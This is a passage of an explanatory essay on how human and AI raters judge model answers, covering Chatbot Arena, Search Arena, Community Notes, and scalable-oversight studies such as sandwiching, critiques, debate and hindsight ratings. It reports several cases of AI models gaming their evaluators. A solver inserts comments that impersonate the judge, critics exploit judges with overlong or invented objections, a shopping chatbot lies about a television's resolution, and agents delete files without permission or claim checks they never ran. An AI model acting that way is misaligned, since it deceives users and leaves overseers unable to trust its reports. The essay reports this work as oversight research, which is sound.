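
Arena has tried to remove part of the reward for style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the regression that produces the scores: the difference between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. They measured the difference in length as

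(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

so that 520 tokens against 500 counts as 0.02, while 40 against 20 counts as 0.33. The regression estimates how much each feature helps an answer win and how strong each model is apart from that. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 rose. Length mattered most, and formatting much less.

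The correction may remove too much, because the regression doesn't distinguish useful explanation from padding. It can also remove too little, because it doesn't measure the authoritative tone that misled raters in Hosking and colleagues' study. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emojis and to how positive an answer sounds, but the extended method still wouldn't correct for the appeal of a calm, confident falsehood.

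The data vendor Surge AI was harsher, disagreeing with 52% of the 500 leaderboard votes it checked. In one example, the winning answer made up something that Dorothy says in *The Wizard of Oz*. If all 500 votes were choices between two answers, Surge's reviewers agreed with the public slightly less often than would be expected by chance. That seems too low for a fair sample of ordinary votes. Surge also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the services of trained raters and would like developers to use them instead of public votes.

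### The leaderboard in 2026

The site remains important despite the criticism. Arena reported in June 2026 that it had more than 10 million monthly users, over 82 million votes and annualised revenue of $100 million. It earns this revenue by selling evaluations to companies, including the developers it ranks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, includes the leaderboard among its measures of technical performance.

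Developers may still test several private versions of a model. Under Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the score of a model tested this way is preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release, which deals with the problem of lucky scores. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. This addresses another complaint by Singh and colleagues, who had counted 205 models that Arena had effectively retired when its official list had 47. The rules don't require developers to publish the scores of versions they abandon, so readers still can't see how many attempts a high score took.

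Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and since May it has counted the resulting votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes two new biases in these votes. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena estimates both effects and subtracts them from the scores.

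Arena now relies less on votes to rank agents, which carry out longer tasks using tools. In June 2026 it launched a ranking based on behaviour in real sessions, such as whether users download the files an agent produces or express disapproval. These measures can also mislead. Until September, the score for following corrections counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model that got things right the first time received no credit. In October Arena introduced its Alignment Index, based on 90,000 sessions with 27 models, which measures failures such as deleting files without permission and claiming to have run checks that never happened. This is closer to a test of honesty than votes on which answer is better, because the session record can show whether the agent ran the check.

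### Votes for answers with citations

WebGPT's researchers had worried that a model might learn to cite whatever raters find convincing. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied how the public votes on answers with citations. Over seven weeks in 2025, they collected 24,069 conversations with 13 models that could search the web, along with 12,652 votes.

They added citations to the same kind of regression that Arena uses for style and found that answers with more citations won more often. They then split the answers from about 800 conversations into separate claims and had a language model compare each claim with the page it cited. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so irrelevant citations were associated with nearly as large an advantage. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

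The result fits the worry about WebGPT but doesn't prove that voters rewarded falsehoods, because a true claim can carry an irrelevant citation. Some citations in this group led to related pages that did not quite support the claim. The researchers did not add or remove citations themselves, so answers with more citations may have won for other reasons, such as covering more of the question. Voters also favoured answers that cited social media and disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia. Wikipedia articles are often too broad or out of date for a question about recent news, so this preference may not reflect poor judgement.

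A second experiment gives some reason to trust the votes. On the ordinary Arena, the researchers compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search. Neither version had a clear lead overall, but voters preferred the one with search on factual questions, even though they could not see its citations. They may have been responding to greater accuracy, or just to more exact dates and figures, which a model can also make up.

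Three experts judged 100 of the Search Arena pairs and agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties. If both answers won about equally often, this is a kappa of 0.36, within the range of the paid raters in earlier audits. Miroyan and colleagues used the check to show that users weren't voting at random, but they don't treat the winning answer as correct, since only the user knows what the question was for.

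### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Arena users vote for the answer they prefer. In Community Notes, a system on the social network X, volunteers write short corrections to posts and rate whether one another's notes are helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who have usually disagreed in their past ratings agree that it is helpful, rather than simply counting votes. Twitter launched the system as Birdwatch in 2021, and Meta adopted a version of the method in 2025.

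The published algorithm predicts each rating, on a scale from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful), as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a baseline, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is to people in general. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's slant, so it is positive when the two match. The program finds the viewpoints that best explain who agreed with whom, without any labels for who is on the left or right. In the basic version, X shows a note when i_n reaches 0.40.

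Suppose the viewpoints are +1 and −1, the baseline is 0.2, and no rater is more generous than another. Two notes each get 100 ratings, 80 from one side and 20 from the other:

| | Helpful, side +1 (80 raters) | Helpful, side −1 (20 raters) | All raters | Note's slant | i_n | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan note | 95% | 15% | 79% | 0.40 | 0.35 | No |
| Bridging note | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |

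The partisan note has more support overall, and a simple vote would choose it. The algorithm attributes much of that support to the raters' viewpoint and shows the other note. (The real program also pulls its estimates towards zero when there are few ratings.)

This helps with errors that only one side makes because agreement within a like-minded group counts for little, unlike in the Dawid–Skene method. It doesn't help with errors that both sides share. For example, if people on both sides believe that muscle turns into fat, they may agree that a note correcting this is unhelpful.

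Evidence on accuracy is encouraging but narrow. In a 2024 research letter in *JAMA*, Matthew Allen and colleagues checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged about 97% of them entirely accurate. Those notes concerned a subject with plenty of published evidence, and the figure does not cover false posts that never got a note.

Coverage is much weaker. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election for which volunteers had written accurate notes. X did not show the notes to all users on 74% of those posts. The group chose the posts, so this isn't a rate for X as a whole, but it fits a design that requires agreement between two sides who seldom agree on divisive subjects.

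Delay further reduces the effect of community notes. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) estimated that reposts fell by about 46% after a note appeared, but by only about 12% over a post's whole life, because most of the sharing had happened before the note appeared.

### Notes that a model writes

Language models can write notes faster than volunteers. In *Supernotes* (2024), De and colleagues had a model read the existing notes on a post and write many possible summaries. A second model, trained on past Community Notes ratings, predicted how a varied panel of raters would judge each summary, and the system kept the one with the best predicted ratings. WebGPT used the same best-of-n selection but rewarded average preference rather than agreement across viewpoints. Participants preferred the Supernotes summary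 to the best existing note about 75% of the time.

In July 2025, X began letting automated writers submit notes, while human raters continued to decide which ones to show. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Haiwen Li and colleagues (2025) propose training the automated writers on those ratings, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. They acknowledge that a model might learn to write persuasive but wrong notes.

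The selection in *Supernotes* already creates some of this pressure. A falsehood that raters on both sides find reasonable would score well, and participants' helpfulness ratings don't establish that the notes were accurate. The model starts from notes that people had already written, which limits how much it can invent. A model that does its own research has no such limit, and if it produces many more notes than volunteers did, each may get less scrutiny.

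### Who votes, and what changes

All of these ratings were voluntary. Search Arena collected about half as many votes as conversations, and Miroyan and colleagues warn that the voters may not represent the wider population. People who press a thumbs-down button may likewise differ from those who notice an error and close the window, and people who don't notice the error can't report it.

None of the systems routinely compares votes with gold labels. Arena's separate leaderboard for prompts from experts also relies on votes. Miroyan and colleagues want future work to measure factual accuracy alongside votes, and how far the two diverge.

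Live systems also change in several ways at once, which makes it hard to attribute a result to any one change. OpenAI's update combined a new reward with changes to memory and data. When Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats, it collected more votes and its scores became more precise, but the new prompts were longer, harder and preceded by more conversation. A model that rose in the rankings that month may have improved, or it may have already been better at the kind of prompt Arena had started to count.

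## Experiments in helping raters judge difficult answers

People who vote on Arena or rate Community Notes judge with whatever knowledge and time they have. Longer time limits and clearer instructions would make their labels more reliable, but only for answers that a careful person can judge. A rater with an afternoon and a physiology textbook can settle the muscle question, but probably not whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, which takes detailed knowledge of both medicine and law.

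In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) expected this problem to grow as AI improves, because more capable systems can give plausible but subtly wrong answers, even without intending to deceive.

One standard for a good judgement is the answer a person would give with all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think, and help in avoiding their biases. Nobody can collect that answer, so research on *scalable oversight* looks for methods that bring ordinary raters closer to it. Irving and Askell argued that the success of these methods depends on human psychology and that researchers must therefore test them on people.

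### Sandwiching

Such a test needs questions that raters can't answer reliably alone but that someone else can mark. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the argument about the vault, proposed a design called *sandwiching*. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than the raters but less so than experts. The raters try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only check the results at the end. Cotra's example was medical advice from GPT-3, which had learned from more medical research than any doctor could read, but also from a great deal of bad advice.

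In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version that used an answer key instead of the experts. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, a collection of school, university and professional exam questions, and from QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues later used. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, which was not enough time to read the story. They answered 100 questions while chatting with an Anthropic model, then a different 100 without the model or web search, and gave their confidence in each answer.

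One randomly chosen trial concerned a widower who sold farmland in 1960. The deed limited any later subdivision to lots of at least two acres with single-family homes. The participant had to decide whether this restriction was an easement, an affirmative covenant, a covenant for quiet enjoyment or a negative covenant.

The participant first described the scenario without listing the options and asked what the restriction was. The model called it a restrictive covenant and gave some alternative names, but none of these were among the options. The participant then reset the conversation, so the model could no longer see its earlier replies, and asked for definitions of the three kinds of covenant. The model defined a negative covenant as a promise not to do certain things. When the participant asked which kind a limit on lot size would be, the model chose a negative covenant. After asking what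 an easement was, the participant reset the conversation again and gave the model the full scenario with all four options. It chose "negative covenant" again. The participant submitted that answer, and the screen showed that it was correct and had added one point to a score out of 100.

The method divided a legal question into definitions, which the participant didn't know, and ordinary reasoning, which the participant could do. The resets exposed answers that the model gave only because they were consistent with its earlier ones. But the participant got all the legal information from the model, so the method would not have caught a mistake that the model made every time.

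| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, combined answer | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Help from the model closed about 55% of the gap between unaided individuals and experts on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY. These results come from four people per task, because Bowman and colleagues hired five but excluded one from each group for doing too well alone. Sandwiching needs raters who lack something the model can supply. The excluded participants scored 84% and 89% without help, well above the others' average with the model, although researchers that year reported that such able raters were hard to hire.

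The model also made people more confident, sometimes too confident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. When the four participants' combined confidence reached the maximum of 99%, the group was right only 81% of the time.

Overconfidence also affects the combined answer. Bowman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that participants gave each option, splitting each participant's remaining probability equally among the other three options. Suppose three people choose the right answer with 60% confidence and a fourth is certain of a wrong one, which counts as 99%. The right answer scores 0.6³ × 0.0033, or about 0.0007, and the wrong one scores 0.133³ × 0.99, or about 0.0023. If a model convinces one rater of a falsehood, that rater can therefore outweigh three who are right but less sure.

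Real supervision would also be harder than this experiment, in which participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which strategies worked. Their accuracy with the model improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the experiment, so seeing the answers probably taught them little. A larger difference is that every question had one clear answer. One commenter on Cotra's proposal compared the real problem to a business owner and a lawyer writing a contract, where the owner doesn't know the law and the lawyer doesn't know exactly what the owner wants. He argued that people have had this problem for centuries and still solve it badly.

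### Critiques written by models

A chatbot can help raters who know what to ask, while a model trained to criticise answers can also point out flaws they had no reason to look for. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries by imitating examples of critiques. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, both in ordinary summaries and in ones people had written to mislead.

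Larger models wrote more helpful critiques. On most tasks they were also better at criticising their own work, although the flaws in that work were harder to find. But Saunders and colleagues concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they can't or don't express in a critique. This is a practical case of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

Finding more flaws doesn't always help a rater compare two answers. If a critic lists three trivial faults in a true answer and misses the one serious error in the other answer, the rater may judge less accurately than they would have without the critic.

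OpenAI applied the idea to computer code in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model trained with RLHF to find bugs. For code with naturally occurring mistakes, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless. However, it sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone but reported fewer imaginary ones.

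Small improvements in raters' judgments could matter a lot after training. In the muscle example with 30% of raters checking, if a good critique cut the share of the other raters who choose the falsehood from 80% to 60%, the true answer's share after training at β = 0.1 would be 96% instead of 8%. If a misleading critique raised the share of those raters choosing the falsehood to 90%, the true answer's share would fall to about 0.5%.

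### Rating claim by claim

Some aids change only how the answers are displayed. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) addresses the difficulty of reading two long answers, remembering what each contains and finding the differences. Its interface uses GPT-4 to split every sentence into claims that each contain one piece of information. It shows less relevant claims in fainter text and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. Raters can also sort the claims by relevance or select a keyword to see every matching claim (*Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, 2026).

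Shi and colleagues tested the interface on 160 people from Prolific. Each person made five comparisons with it and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. Accuracy was 66.3% with the new interface and 61.6% with the ordinary display, and comparisons took an average of 18 seconds longer with the new interface. Excluding participants who had rated themselves completely certain raised the accuracy gain from 4.7 to 6.4 percentage points.

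"Accuracy" here means agreement with the original crowdworker's label in HH-RLHF. Since many of those labels are mistaken, the experiment may understate the gain. If 76% of the labels were right, as an earlier calculation suggested, and their errors were independent of the participants', the participants' true accuracy would have risen from about 72% to 81%. But if the crowdworkers and participants shared the same biases, some of the measured gain may have come from the interface leading participants to the same wrong answers as the crowdworkers.

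The experiment also provides little evidence about truthfulness. Shi and colleagues asked which answer was more helpful, and they removed questions that needed professional knowledge, such as how a rock turns into a crystal, which left only ten comparisons. Splitting an answer into claims might weaken the effect of a confident tone, but a rater who sees the claim that unused muscle becomes fat still has to know that it is false. RELIC, an earlier tool that also splits answers into claims, marks how confident the model is in each one. This can help people choose which claims to check, although the model may be confident in a false claim.

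### Debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. Both try to win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Irving and Askell hoped that telling the truth would be the best strategy, because a misleading debater would eventually run out of replies to an honest one.

They built a game to illustrate this. Two people can see a photograph of a dog, but the judge can't. One argues that it shows a dog and the other that it shows a cat. They can describe parts of the picture and draw rectangles around them, and at the end each can reveal a single pixel. In one game, the liar called a floppy ear a cat's pointed ear. The honest player replied that part of the head would then be at a certain spot, but that spot showed bricks. The liar answered that the ear was sticking out from behind the bricks. The honest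 player then pointed to a place where that would produce a visible edge, and the liar resigned. The judge didn't need to see the whole picture because one pixel could settle the remaining dispute.

Honest players usually won in informal play. Irving and Askell warned that this might not carry over to AI, since a judge could catch a human liar by demanding many details quickly. In an informal debate about computer science, the judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest debater didn't know about the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. In the next debate, a judge could ask questions.

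They suspected that debate amplifies a judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. It could help judges who can follow arguments and give up a bias to reach answers they would not have found alone, but judges who like hearing their prejudices confirmed would reward debaters for confirming them. If so, debate may work only when judges are above some threshold of ability, and make judgements worse when they are below it. Training, selection or teamwork might raise judges above that threshold, as they had improved amateur forecasters.

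In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested whether written arguments help people judge answers about a story they haven't read in full. People who had read a QuALITY story wrote arguments for a right and a wrong answer, and judges chose between the two. The arguments didn't make the judges significantly more accurate, even with a round of counter-arguments. Relevant extracts from the story did help, so the judges seem to have needed evidence more than arguments.

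Later debates gave judges more evidence. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues used skilled human debaters who could quote the story. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from only one expert, who argued for the wrong answer in half the cases. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time. People who saw only the question and the possible answers were right 60% of the time, but part of that difference might come from the judges having read quotations.

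In these experiments the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, so a quotation from it could often settle the matter. A supervisor may instead have all the text but be unable to follow the reasoning. DeepMind researchers found more mixed results in 2024 when the debaters had no extra information, though the judges were language models rather than people.

### Training models to debate

Even if debate helps on a fixed set of arguments, it might fail once training teaches the debaters what persuades the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind in August 2026. The judge was always a language model, so the results don't show how human judges would do. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback.)

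A model wrote solutions to competition-style mathematics problems, and a weaker model, which could solve about 66% of the problems itself, judged whether the final answers were correct. In the debate version, the stronger model also played a critic that argued against each solution before the judge decided. The judge gave eight verdicts on each solution. If six accepted it, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. In both versions, the researchers used the answer key only to measure the effects of training.

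Without a critic, the solver's accuracy rose and then fell while its reward kept increasing. The solver learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's verdicts kept tracking correctness for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak.

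Peak accuracy was only slightly higher with debate, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without it. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between training without debate and training on the answer key. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

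Debate worked only with restrictions. When critics could write as much as they liked, they won on almost every problem by producing long critiques that the judge found convincing. The researchers therefore penalised critiques that exceeded a word limit, set between 50 and 150 words, but the limit also prevented critics from fully explaining subtle errors. They think that without such a restriction, critics will exploit the judge by default. Wells and colleagues (2026) used an easier set of problems and found that accuracy rose, but critics learned to win with spurious objections.

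Kenton and colleagues also asked the judge to pick the better of two solutions, as developers usually ask human raters to do. The solver learned to exploit the judge even faster than when the judge rated one solution at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. The same could happen with people, though this experiment didn't test it.

Another experiment cast doubt on the assumption that truth is easy to defend. A critic learned to recognise correct solutions well when the researchers trained it with the answer key. It improved only slowly when they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent. A critic can therefore identify the truth and still fail to convince a weaker judge.

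### Ratings after the consequences

Raters can also judge better if they see what happens when someone follows the advice. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a shopping chatbot. Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and the shop has none. The honest answer would disappoint the customer, but if the chatbot claims that one set has 8K resolution, the customer leaves happy and only later learns that it doesn't.

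A customer who rates the chat immediately has to predict how good the purchase will be, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. Liang and colleagues valued a purchase that failed the requirement at −1, buying nothing at 0, and a suitable purchase at the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, which is at most 1. Suppose the false claim makes the customer 90% sure that the television is suitable and the cheapest available. The customer then expects buying it to be worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, and so prefers the lie to the truth, which would lead to no purchase and a value of 0. After the television arrives and fails the requirement, the purchase is worth −1, which is worse than buying nothing.

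Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. A language model played the customer, who talked to the chatbot and decided what to buy. The simulated customer rated the service only after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. Exaggerating gains the chatbot nothing, even if the simulator makes mistakes, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed about the product.

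Researchers trained one version of a chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome. The training ratings did not come from people. Two hundred people on Prolific then tested the finished chatbots, half using each version.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
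| Satisfaction after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who returned the item | 64% | 23% |

Customers were about equally satisfied right after the chat, so immediate ratings would have shown almost none of the difference. Training on simulated outcomes also raised the chatbot's scores on TruthfulQA, although the training covered only shopping. On a separate test for made-up information, the chatbot averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 44% for the original model and 43% for the one trained on immediate ratings.

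Hindsight works well here because a buyer soon learns a television's resolution. But someone who believes that muscle turns into fat may exercise for years without learning that this is false, and a simulator with the same misconception would confirm it. In the human test, people who didn't buy anything also learned nothing more about the products, so they could have failed to mark down a chatbot that wrongly said no set had 8K resolution.

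### Replacing raters with models and rubrics

The shopping and mathematics experiments both used models as raters during training. A model doesn't get tired or skip long documents, as human raters may when their reading time is unpaid, and it can repeat a judgement eight times for little money. Using models therefore removes many careless errors and some of the random variation between raters.

Other errors remain, including any bias toward length and confidence that the judge learned from human preferences. Eight verdicts from the same model also tend to repeat its mistakes, just as similar raters tend to repeat each other's. The judge in the mathematics experiment was easily swayed by authoritative language, as were human raters in earlier studies. Models in the choice-blindness study usually gave in when pressed to reconsider a choice, and a critic could learn to exploit this.

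A rubric can correct a judge that pays attention to the wrong things. If its criteria include "says that muscle does not turn into fat", an answer that claims it does will fail that criterion, however fluent it is. But whoever writes the rubric has to know the fact. A criterion such as "is accurate" still leaves the judge to work out whether the answer is true, and a list of required points may give credit to an answer that includes them all along with a made-up claim that the rubric's writer didn't anticipate.

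Someone also has to check the judge. Experts can mark a sample of answers and compare their verdicts with the judge's, but one check before training isn't enough. In the mathematics experiment, the judge's verdicts became less reliable even though the judge hadn't changed, because the solver learned to write solutions that fooled it. A developer would have to keep getting expert verdicts on the model's latest answers, especially those the judge scores highly. This takes far fewer expert hours than having experts rate every answer, but it doesn't help where no expert can tell who is right.

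### When the helper is wrong

An assistant can raise raters' average accuracy while making them less accurate on the questions it gets wrong. Suppose raters are right 60% of the time alone and the assistant is right 80% of the time. With its help, they are right 90% of the time when it is right but only 20% of the time when it is wrong. Their average accuracy rises to 76%, but on the questions the assistant gets wrong, it falls from 60% to 20%. If the assistant is also the model in training, the labels will contain its own mistakes, and training will reinforce them.

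Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept false claims that sounded confident, because the participants knew too little to check them. They were aware that the model was unreliable, and some protected themselves by asking it for facts and definitions before asking for its opinion. The model also sometimes agreed with their misunderstandings. Bansal and colleagues (2021) had earlier found that simple explanations from an AI system tended to make people trust it too much, and that human-AI teams did worse if people saw the AI's answer before trying the problem themselves.

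The 2023 debate study comes closest to a direct test, since its single expert argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges did worse when this expert was more skilled, but better when debaters were more skilled. An opponent therefore seems to give some protection against a persuasive helper, though it may not be enough if the judge is weak. In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues limited the judge's reasoning and told the critic to mislead it. The critic invented errors, and the judge often believed them. The solver's accuracy still improved about as much as with an ordinary critic, perhaps because solving the problem remained the easiest way to win.

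Developers can also ask people to judge only the claims where they are likely to improve on an AI rater. In 2025 Rishub Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined human and AI ratings of whether a model's statements were true, using the AI rater's confidence to decide how to combine them. The combined ratings were more accurate than either kind alone. For example, suppose an AI rater is confident about 70% of claims and is right on 95% of those and 60% of the rest, while people are right on 75% of both groups. The AI alone would be right 84.5% of the time, but giving people the uncertain claims would raise that to 89%. This would not catch falsehoods that the AI confidently rates as true.

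Jain and colleagues also gave people an AI fact-checking assistant. People relied on it too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only the search results and evidence it had found. This fits the 2022 debate results, in which extracts helped judges and arguments did not. But an assistant can still mislead people through the evidence it chooses, as WebGPT sometimes did.
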